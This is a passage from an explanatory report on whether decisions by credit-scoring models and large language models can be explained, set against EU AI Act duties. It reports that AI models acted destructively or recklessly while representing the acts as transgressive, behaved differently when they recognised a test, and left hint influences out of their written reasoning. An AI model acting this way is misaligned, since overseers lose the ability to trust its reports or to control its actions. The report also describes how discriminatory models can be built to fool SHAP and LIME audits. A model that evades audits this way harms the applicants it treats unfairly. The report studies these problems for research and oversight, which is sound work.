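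In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and compared SHAP and LIME explanations of it. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but ordered them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean the same order). SHAP's value for income was positive for about half of the applicants and negative for the rest. This split may be correct, since a high income should lower the estimated risk and a low income should raise it, though Pratama and Tseng treat it as instability.

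Even a single method can give different numbers depending on how the data is prepared. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical factors into bands, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges. The grouping left the model's accuracy unchanged but shifted SHAP's numbers by up to 59 times the method's own random variation. The ranking of factors hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. A lender that must name a few principal reasons would therefore be fine, but if it told an applicant that her age counted twice as much as her job, that ratio might result from how the data was prepared.

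*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings of factors across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest factors ranked consistently, but the rankings of those in between varied a lot. Some of this variation could reflect real differences between the models, because two models may depend on different factors, as models 1 and 2 do. Even so, a middle-ranking reason in a refusal letter may depend on which model the lender happened to train.

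Turning the numbers into prose can introduce further errors, and Górski's proposal to have language models write the justifications would involve this step. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most influential factors for an applicant, along with their directions. In the case they audited, the model said three factors raised the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This is only one case, and the model was weak by current standards. A better one would probably make fewer such mistakes. Pratama and Tseng sensibly recommend checking the text after the model writes it instead of relying on careful prompts.

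### Impossibility results

Some of these problems would remain even if the methods ran perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like SHAP, satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions must add up to the difference between the case's output and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each factor's attribution depends only on its own effect.

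If the possible models are moderately varied, as neural networks are, using these attributions to predict how the model responds when a factor changes is provably no more reliable than random guessing. For any such attribution, there are models that share it but respond to the change in completely different ways.

Completeness can make attributions misleading. Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant's income produces the average score. Her attributions must add up to zero, so income gets zero, although it is the only thing that affects her score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

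The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP doesn't necessarily mislead in every application. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work. But the methods did poorly in experiments on eight standard datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out.

### When the lender has something to hide

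So far, the lender has been trying to explain its model honestly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the altered files these methods rely on. Such files often look unlike real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell them apart. They then built models that discriminated on real files and behaved innocently on altered ones:

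- If the file looks real, decide by race alone.
- If the file looks altered, decide by a harmless factor.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) tested models built to discriminate on real records but behave innocently when they detected the edited records that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model. The models discriminated by race on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and by gender on German credit data. LIME and SHAP mostly received the innocent outputs, so their explanations made the models look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. An auditor could also use edits that are harder to detect, such as changing only the gender in otherwise real files.

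Bordt and colleagues argue that a company doesn't need to cheat this openly. A lender and an applicant who may challenge its refusal have opposed interests, and the lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data that stand in for unknown factors. Each choice can be defensible on its own. Suppose the lender runs model 4 in a town where people with good loan histories live in both kinds of neighbourhood. It compares the applicant only with people from her own kind of neighbourhood, half of whom have good histories. SHAP then gives −0.5 to loan history and 0 to postcode, just as it would for model 1. The lender could defend comparing her with her neighbours, but the explanation doesn't show that another postcode would have got her the loan.

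An outside examiner would struggle to object to any of this because there is no agreed correct setting. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners who can run the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. They still consider post-hoc explanations useful where everyone has the same goal, as when engineers look for faults in their own model.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is right about attributions, because there is no single correct way to divide responsibility for a refusal among interacting factors. But the claim is too strong when applied to causes, because the lender's choice of explanation method doesn't change whether a different postcode would have got this applicant the loan.

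### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Regulators who wanted to require faithful explanations would have no standard test to refer to. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They report that the field has no agreed measures, and usually no correct answers to compare explanations with.

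In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, published in April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul used expert ratings instead. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, decided which properties each provision of the Act requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. These are some of the ratings, with DiCE as the example of counterfactual search:

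| Property | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that matter | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Misses no factor that matters | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stable under small changes | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses few factors | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP, scored 0.67. The same formula gives LIME 0.40.

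The ranking is a reasonable summary of expert opinion, but it can't show that SHAP gives true explanations. ChatGPT-4o drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. The final ratings are therefore the researchers' own judgments, though the drafts may have influenced them. The ratings only compare the ten methods with each other, so the best could still be poor. The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights, but that test kept the ratings fixed.

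Some of the ratings are also hard to accept. SHAP's 5 for including only relevant factors is wrong for the version that follows correlations, which counted the postcode as a factor in model 1. Its 4 for resisting manipulation seems too high given the experiments by Slack and colleagues. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not prove legal compliance. They also define an explanation as an answer to a question that helps someone understand, a definition that does not require a causal account.

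### Testing the model directly

The best reply to this criticism is that a lender can test the model directly instead of relying on attributions. A scoring model is usually a fixed program that returns the same answer for the same file, so the lender can change a factor, rerun the file and report what happened. Testing every combination of two yes-or-no factors takes only four runs.

Larger models need more runs, but each run takes little time. Suppose a model has 20 factors and an analyst tries ten values of each, alone and in pairs. That requires 200 single edits and 19,000 paired ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), one model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds and another took about 19 minutes. At those speeds, all the edits would take a small fraction of a second on the first model and about four minutes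 on the second.

Direct tests have limits too. The analyst could miss an effect that appears only when three factors change together, and a model like the one Slack and colleagues built could still react to unrealistic edits. Someone also has to choose which results to tell the applicant, and the lender could do so selectively. But each result is a fact about the model that a supervisor can check, so the lender can mislead only by leaving results out, which is much harder if it must also give the supervisor the full list. Bilodeau and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues, both severe critics of attribution, recommend direct queries.

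### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should avoid the problem by building models that people can understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

A leading example is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. It learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, much as a traditional credit scorecard adds up points. If an applicant's income contributes −0.8 to her score, an analyst can read that number off the income curve and see what any other income would have contributed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes EBM explanations of individual predictions as exact.

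Recent evidence suggests that a good interpretable model loses little or no accuracy on data in tables, which is mostly what lenders have, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to such models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets and scored them by the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs averaged 0.919, and two popular black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, both averaged about 0.917. The EBMs' small lead came from the 16 artificial datasets, and the three were about level on the 24 real ones. In the heart-disease study, an EBM scored 0.843 and the best black box scored 0.844.

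Older and simpler models risk a greater loss of accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression, which resembles a basic scorecard, with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.701 to XGBoost's 0.716 on one dataset, but 0.476 to 0.942 on another. Very compact models also have drawbacks. In the comparison on 40 datasets, the most compact designs trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that models built to be sparse took much longer to train.

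A lender can't be sure in advance which case it is in, but it can train both kinds of model and compare them. The gain from added complexity may be small in credit. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a well-tuned random forest, a standard black-box method, though that comparison doesn't include an EBM.

An interpretable model can still be unfair, and its owner can still be dishonest. Model 2 is as easy to understand as a model can be, yet it refuses people because of their postcode. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when the provider has something to hide. A lender could publish one formula and use another, though if the published formula is additive, a refused applicant could detect the switch by recalculating her own score.

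## Can anyone show why a large language model produced an output?

Researchers can only partly show why a large language model produced an output. They can show that a particular phrase in the prompt, or a particular internal step, affected what the model wrote, but they can't yet list everything that affected it, even for a one-word answer.

Causes in the prompt are the easiest to test. Suppose the lender replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision. An analyst could change the postcode, leave every other word unchanged, run both versions many times and compare the decisions. But a long application contains thousands of words, and she has to suspect the postcode before she can test it. Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier.

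### The model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text faithfully described what caused the answer, every output would come with an explanation that took almost no extra work to produce.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning includes what caused its answer by adding hints to questions. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt changed, though outputs can also vary by chance. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning supports C using only the facts of the question, it has probably left out a cause of the answer.

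*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known results, from an Anthropic team's 2025 study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had affected its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was no more likely to be faithful. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

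Young gave the same kind of test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs that included a hint. The share of these runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did.

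The best of these models did far better than the two from 2025, but the exact figures depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. When Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. The answer disclosed the hint in about a third of cases. If the lender's model worked like this, its refusal letters would usually omit an influence that appeared in its reasoning.

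Another test measures whether the written steps affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts a step as necessary if the answer changes without it, and as sufficient if that step alone is enough to recover the answer. On simple sentiment and mathematics tasks, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Low figures don't prove that the reasoning is false, because two steps might make the same point, so that deleting either one changes nothing, just as correcting only one factor changed nothing in model 3. But if most steps make no difference on their own, an analyst can't identify the causes of an answer just by reading the steps.

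Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people monitor models even if it does not exactly mirror the computation. A monitor that reads thousands of transcripts can still be useful if it misses some cases of each type of misbehaviour. But a refused applicant has only one explanation, and even if 90% of explanations mention what influenced the output, she can't tell from that rate whether hers does.

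A model's written steps sometimes reverse the real order of its reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. The researchers found the reversal by examining the model's internal computations, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

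### Copying a value from one run to another

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The most direct way to test whether an activation matters is activation patching, in which an analyst copies it from one run into another. Take the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". An analyst could patch it like this:

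1. Run the sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save the activations. The model answers "Sacramento".
2. Run the original sentence. The model answers "Austin".
3. Run the original again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how far the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

The measure is often a difference, D, between the model's scores for the two words:

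effect = (D after patching − D for Dallas) / (D for Oakland − D for Dallas)

Suppose the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin" is −4 in the Dallas run, +4 in the Oakland run and +2 after patching. The effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so patching this one activation moved the score difference three quarters of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value. By repeating the procedure for every layer and position, the analyst can map where the difference between the two cities affects the output.

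This is an intervention in much the same sense as editing an applicant's file, but a whole activation contains many kinds of information. The map therefore shows where something made a difference, but can't identify whether it was the state, the city or a memorised phrase. The choice of the second prompt also limits the result. Dallas and Oakland are both American cities, so the comparison can't reveal steps that both prompts share, such as the one that makes the model answer with a capital.

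### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers have to break an activation into parts with recognisable meanings to find out what it represents. Single neurons are poor candidates for these parts because most respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the parts of a language model that process information at each token. The units of this second network are called features. Training minimised a sum of two terms:

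loss = error in imitating the model + λ × amount of feature activity

The second term keeps most features inactive at any moment, which makes the active ones easier to interpret, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to accuracy. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active at each token. The researchers labelled features mainly by reading passages that activated them. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might make the model more likely to say "Austin".

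They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt and a single output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. The strength of an arrow from s to t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. The contributions add up like points on a credit scorecard. They do so only because the researchers freeze some parts of the model at the values they had on that prompt, including the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.

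The second network imitates the model imperfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes. These make up the difference so that the final output matches the model's, but nobody can interpret them.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt shows a two-step route that a person might take. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name some capital. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the output "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model combines the two-step route with a shortcut.

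At this point the route is only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the imitation. To test it, the researchers changed the features' activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Change | Effect inside the model | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |
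| Replace "Texas" with California features from the Oakland prompt | The model has California where it had Texas | "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", there would be no particular reason to expect that inserting California would make it answer with California's capital. The researchers also inserted places other than US states, and some of these had to be inserted more strongly before the answer changed.

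The researchers suppressed a group of features by forcing it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which goes further than switching it off. This is a bit like testing a scoring model on an applicant with a negative income. The language model may never enter such a state by itself, so the exact size of an effect is less informative than its direction. The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

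### Checking a simpler algorithm

The Dallas explanation is a two-step algorithm: find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. Causal abstraction is a way to check whether a network implements such an algorithm. The analyst matches each variable in the algorithm, such as "state", to some part of the network, then makes the same swap in both. For example, if she runs the algorithm on Dallas but replaces the state with the one from the Oakland run, it returns Sacramento. The network should also return Sacramento when she swaps the matching part. The more often the two agree over many such swaps, the better the algorithm is as an abstraction of the network.

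A correct answer is therefore not enough to explain an output. A lookup table that lists Austin next to Dallas gives the same answer as the two-line algorithm, but it has no "state", so it can't predict what happens when somebody swaps one state for another.

An explanation of how a model adds can pass some of these tests and fail others. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, 5, another estimates the sum's rough size, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the final 9 should then give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two-path account is roughly right, but something else also affects the last digit.

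An algorithm that passes every test may not be the only one that can. Méloux and colleagues searched a tiny network and found two different algorithms that passed. Their network is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which give few chances to tell rival algorithms apart. A language model gives far more chances, but it also has far more places to look for a match. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires explanations to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least rule out candidates that do well on only one.

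### What the graphs leave out

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much their graphs captured, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. Run by itself, the imitation chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. In the graphs, about 61% of the influence from prompt to output passed only through features, without going through error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even then they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

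These figures describe tools that are more than a year and a half old, and researchers have since changed several parts of the method. The gaps the 2025 team identified are still a good guide to what an explanation of an output needs.

The biggest gap was that the graphs didn't explain attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show that the model drew on that word because "Aunt" came just before it. When asked which of three years was the end of the Second World War, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A loan applicant given this kind of explanation would learn that her file had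 been marked for refusal, but not why. Anthropic's researchers published a partial remedy in July 2025. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's papers, describes it as a method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add this information to the graphs.

Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that matters most. When someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts like this are hard for the imitation network, and they are often the ones people most want explained.

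The graphs omit other causes because they show only active features, and an output can also depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. If the model invents a fact about a famous person, part of the explanation may be that these features were inactive. An analyst has to guess which inactive features to add to the graph.

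### Doubts about learned features

Features may be the wrong units for explaining an output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some contexts, and features became more specific as the imitation network grew. Researchers group related features by hand to deal with this, but then part of the explanation comes from the person who did the grouping.

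Making the imitation network bigger improved its match with the model's normal activity, with diminishing returns. But when the researchers changed a feature and followed the effects through later layers, the effects in the imitation diverged from those in the original, and the mismatch in their sizes grew with more features. So a network can get better at copying a model's normal activity while getting no better, or even somewhat worse, at predicting the effects of interventions, which a causal account needs to do.

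Other groups have had trouble with related tools. The research organisation EleutherAI hoped to describe each feature in words, have a language model predict from the description when the feature should be active, and put the predictions back into the original model. One obstacle was that the features did not perfectly reproduce the model's activations, even before anyone described them. In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a reader summed up the split between laboratories in 2025, with Google DeepMind against such features and Anthropic in favour. Anthropic's work made the reader more favourable towards them, but the reader thought that researchers could still say only roughly what a cluster of features does.

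Comparisons between methods have not settled which units to use. In the 2025 tests, features that could feed into many later layers did much better than features confined to one layer, with 61% of the influence avoiding error nodes compared with 37%. Both did better than the model's own neurons. But *ADAG* (2026) returns to neurons, using a tracing algorithm that performed best in another 2026 study. This approach leaves the model's ordinary computation intact, so there are no imitation errors to correct.

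### Labour and computing time

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could spot the main mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing that picture took longer. Each graph explains a single token, and a 300-word letter has about 400 tokens. At one hour per token, a full account would take an analyst ten working weeks.

She would not need all of them. If the lender's model wrote "refused" near the start, she could trace just that word. This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because "refused" may then depend mostly on the model's earlier sentences, each of which also needs an explanation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens within the reasoning and combines them into one small graph per sentence to detect text that departs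 from the model's internal computation.

Researchers are using AI to do much of the manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into groups based on their descriptions. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step. The three researchers also had it annotate 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text, and used a second model to pick out the interesting ones for people to review.

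Patel and colleagues knew that their prompts should have an intermediate step and what it should be, whereas the earlier one-in-four figure covered prompts of many kinds, so the 97% does not mean that researchers can now explain nearly every output. A group labelled "Texas" is also only a hypothesis until someone changes it and sees a different answer. But drawing up hypotheses, one of the main practical obstacles in 2025, now takes much less work.

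Computing time is a smaller problem. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), producing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one high-end processor. Training an imitation network for a new model takes a lot of computing at the start, but the developer can then reuse the network.

### Explaining frontier models in 2026

Developers now examine the internals of their most capable models before release, but they mostly explain kinds of behaviour rather than single outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, describes experiments with attribution graphs and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

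The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, goes further by including a section on the internal representations behind destructive actions, such as deleting things the user wanted to keep. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, representations of positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Few people would have guessed this from the model's written reasoning. In one training episode, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

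In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 is "aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The evidence comes from interpretability analyses, so a more cautious reading is that representations associated with breaking rules are active at the time. That would show that the model distinguishes these actions from ordinary ones, but not why it takes them anyway.

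Newer tools put a model's internal state into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of Claude to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the second copy succeeds, the text must have carried most of the information. AI Beat (2026) reports that Claude sometimes replied in an unexpected language, and the descriptions suggested that it was guessing the user's language from faint cues. Anthropic used this clue to trace the behaviour to malformed training data.

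But the text can carry the information without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers first trained the describing copy on entirely implausible statements. After the full training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet the rebuilt activations were nearly as accurate as usual. The statements in effect served as a code between the two copies. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, calls invented explanations a significant shortcoming of the method and asks for reliable ways to test it. Researchers therefore need to test a fluent description of an activation as they would a fluent chain of thought, by changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens.

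The second tool, the Jacobian lens, is easier to test in this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces it and applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation there affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores gives a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In some safety tests, it included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of those words, the model sometimes misbehaved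 in ways it had not before, which is causal evidence that recognising a test had affected its behaviour.

The lens covers only part of the computation. It works with single tokens, so concepts that need several are hard to capture, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers also found that most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens shows. When they suppressed the part it does show, the model could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. If the lender's model consistently marked down certain postcodes, the lens might therefore never show it.

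### Can anyone else get the same account?

Of the three conditions for a replicable account, reproducing the output is fairly easy with attribution graphs for someone who has a copy of the model. An attribution graph explains the score of one token after a fixed text, so random sampling does not affect that score, although small rounding differences can.

Independent analysis is much harder, because outsiders can run interventions inside open-weight models but not inside models whose parameters are secret. The studies of Claude are by Anthropic's own researchers. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs on popular open models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tries the method on a task where a model must name a number larger than the one in the prompt. Researchers had already worked out part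 of that mechanism by other means, so the task is a good one for comparing accounts.

Analysts with access to the same model can still disagree about why it produced an output. Mahale got conflicting statements about GPT-2 small by changing only a tool's settings. Analysts who build attribution graphs make similar choices about what to prune, how to group features and what to call the groups. Automated grouping could make these choices uniform if everyone used the same program, but everyone's results would then contain that program's mistakes.

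The record on new interventions is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. Predictions were good for effects a few layers later but much worse for more distant ones. The tests also somewhat favored the graphs, because the researchers usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their method also guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the final output.

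On this evidence, a claim such as "the model used an intermediate step about Texas" can meet all three conditions on an open-weight model, but a claim that the graph shows the whole computation can't meet the third.

### Will accounts ever be nearly complete?

Some researchers think that near-complete accounts are possible in principle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. It calls this principle of "explanatory optimism" a conjecture and says that the field's success depends on it. According to EleutherAI, full success would mean that people could interpret every feature and every operation on features, and so could in effect rewrite the entire model in understandable terms.

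The main reason for doubt comes from Lindsey and colleagues, whose most consistent finding was how complex the mechanisms were, even behind simple answers. They suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe these mechanisms faithfully, though they expect better methods to close many of the gaps. But Anthropic describes a change in its own work, from mapping the mechanisms of models towards applying its methods to real models to understand their behaviour, which can be done without ever completing the map.

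The disagreement is partly about whether the unexplained remainder will shrink. So far, new methods have reduced it more than larger versions of old ones, so progress is likely but hard to forecast. The disagreement is also about who has to understand the result. A person can't use a graph with a million nodes, but an AI system might, and Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility that features will one day need to be interpretable only to AI. People could still check such an explanation by testing its predictions, but they couldn't understand it, so it would not meet Vaassen's definition of transparency.

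How much of the model an analyst needs to understand depends on the claim. She can show that the postcode contributed to a refusal by finding one well-tested route from the postcode to the decision, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the model. But to show that the applicant's ethnicity played no part, she has to rule out every route by which it could have affected the decision, including those through error nodes, silent features and attention. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem with their 2025 methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

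## What does each duty cost, and who pays?

Explaining outputs usually costs a company more than publishing results if someone tests the explanations, but it can cost much less if nobody does. The comparison also depends on the kind of model, how many people get explanations, and who holds the records. Official estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act include no measured cost of explaining a decision.

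*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists seven costs of explanation: designing it into the system, lost accuracy, storing logs, exposing trade secrets, conflicts with other policies such as security, less freedom to decide differently later, and slower innovation. The paper gives no monetary estimates. It suggests rating each cost low, medium or high and comparing it with the benefits, which grow with the harm the system could do. Publishing results can create most of these costs too, though often on a different scale.

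### The European Commission's estimates

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission paid for a study of compliance costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed an average system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated how many minutes each task would take and priced the time at €32 an hour, a rate most experts at their workshop thought too low.

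| Requirement | Estimated cost per system | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Checking the data and testing for bias and other risks |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Paperwork, plus a twentieth of a data officer's time |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Instructions, known limits and risks, answering queries |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Staff time, mostly at the deployer |
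| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Work that the Commission expected most companies to do anyway |

The Commission based its own forecast on these figures. It put the first three rows at around €10,000 in total, then cut this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of the work without a law.

The €3,627 pays for 6,800 minutes of work, mostly general paperwork rather than explanation. Writing instructions takes 1,500 minutes, and describing risks to safety and rights takes another 1,505. Renda and colleagues also listed design changes that would make a system's outputs explainable, but gave no amount for them. They found little academic literature on that cost and thought that only companies could verify it. They also expected a duty to explain individual decisions on request, but the calculation has no separate line for it. The closest item is 1,800 minutes for answering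 queries, which they label as monthly but count only once. If a company spent that time every month, it would cost €11,520 a year, more than three times the whole estimate.

The study also priced certification by an outside assessor. The assessor would spend 19 hours on robustness and accuracy, 15 of them running tests, and two hours reading the information the company provides. The estimate includes no time for testing whether that information is true.

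Critics attacked the estimates for reasons unrelated to the cost of explaining a decision. Tech Monitor reported a claim by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. An EU official replied that this was the maximum for a larger firm building a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left such systems out of the estimate because most companies making AI already had them. CEPS (2021), the institute that led the study, objected that the think tank had applied the costs to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would incur them.

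Later official figures don't give the cost of each duty either. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecast savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total covers reforms of data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates behind these reforms overly simplistic and one-sided.

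### Cost per system and cost per decision

The invented lender can calculate its approval rates once a year, and the work hardly grows if it has ten million applicants instead of 10,000. The cost of explanations rises with their number:

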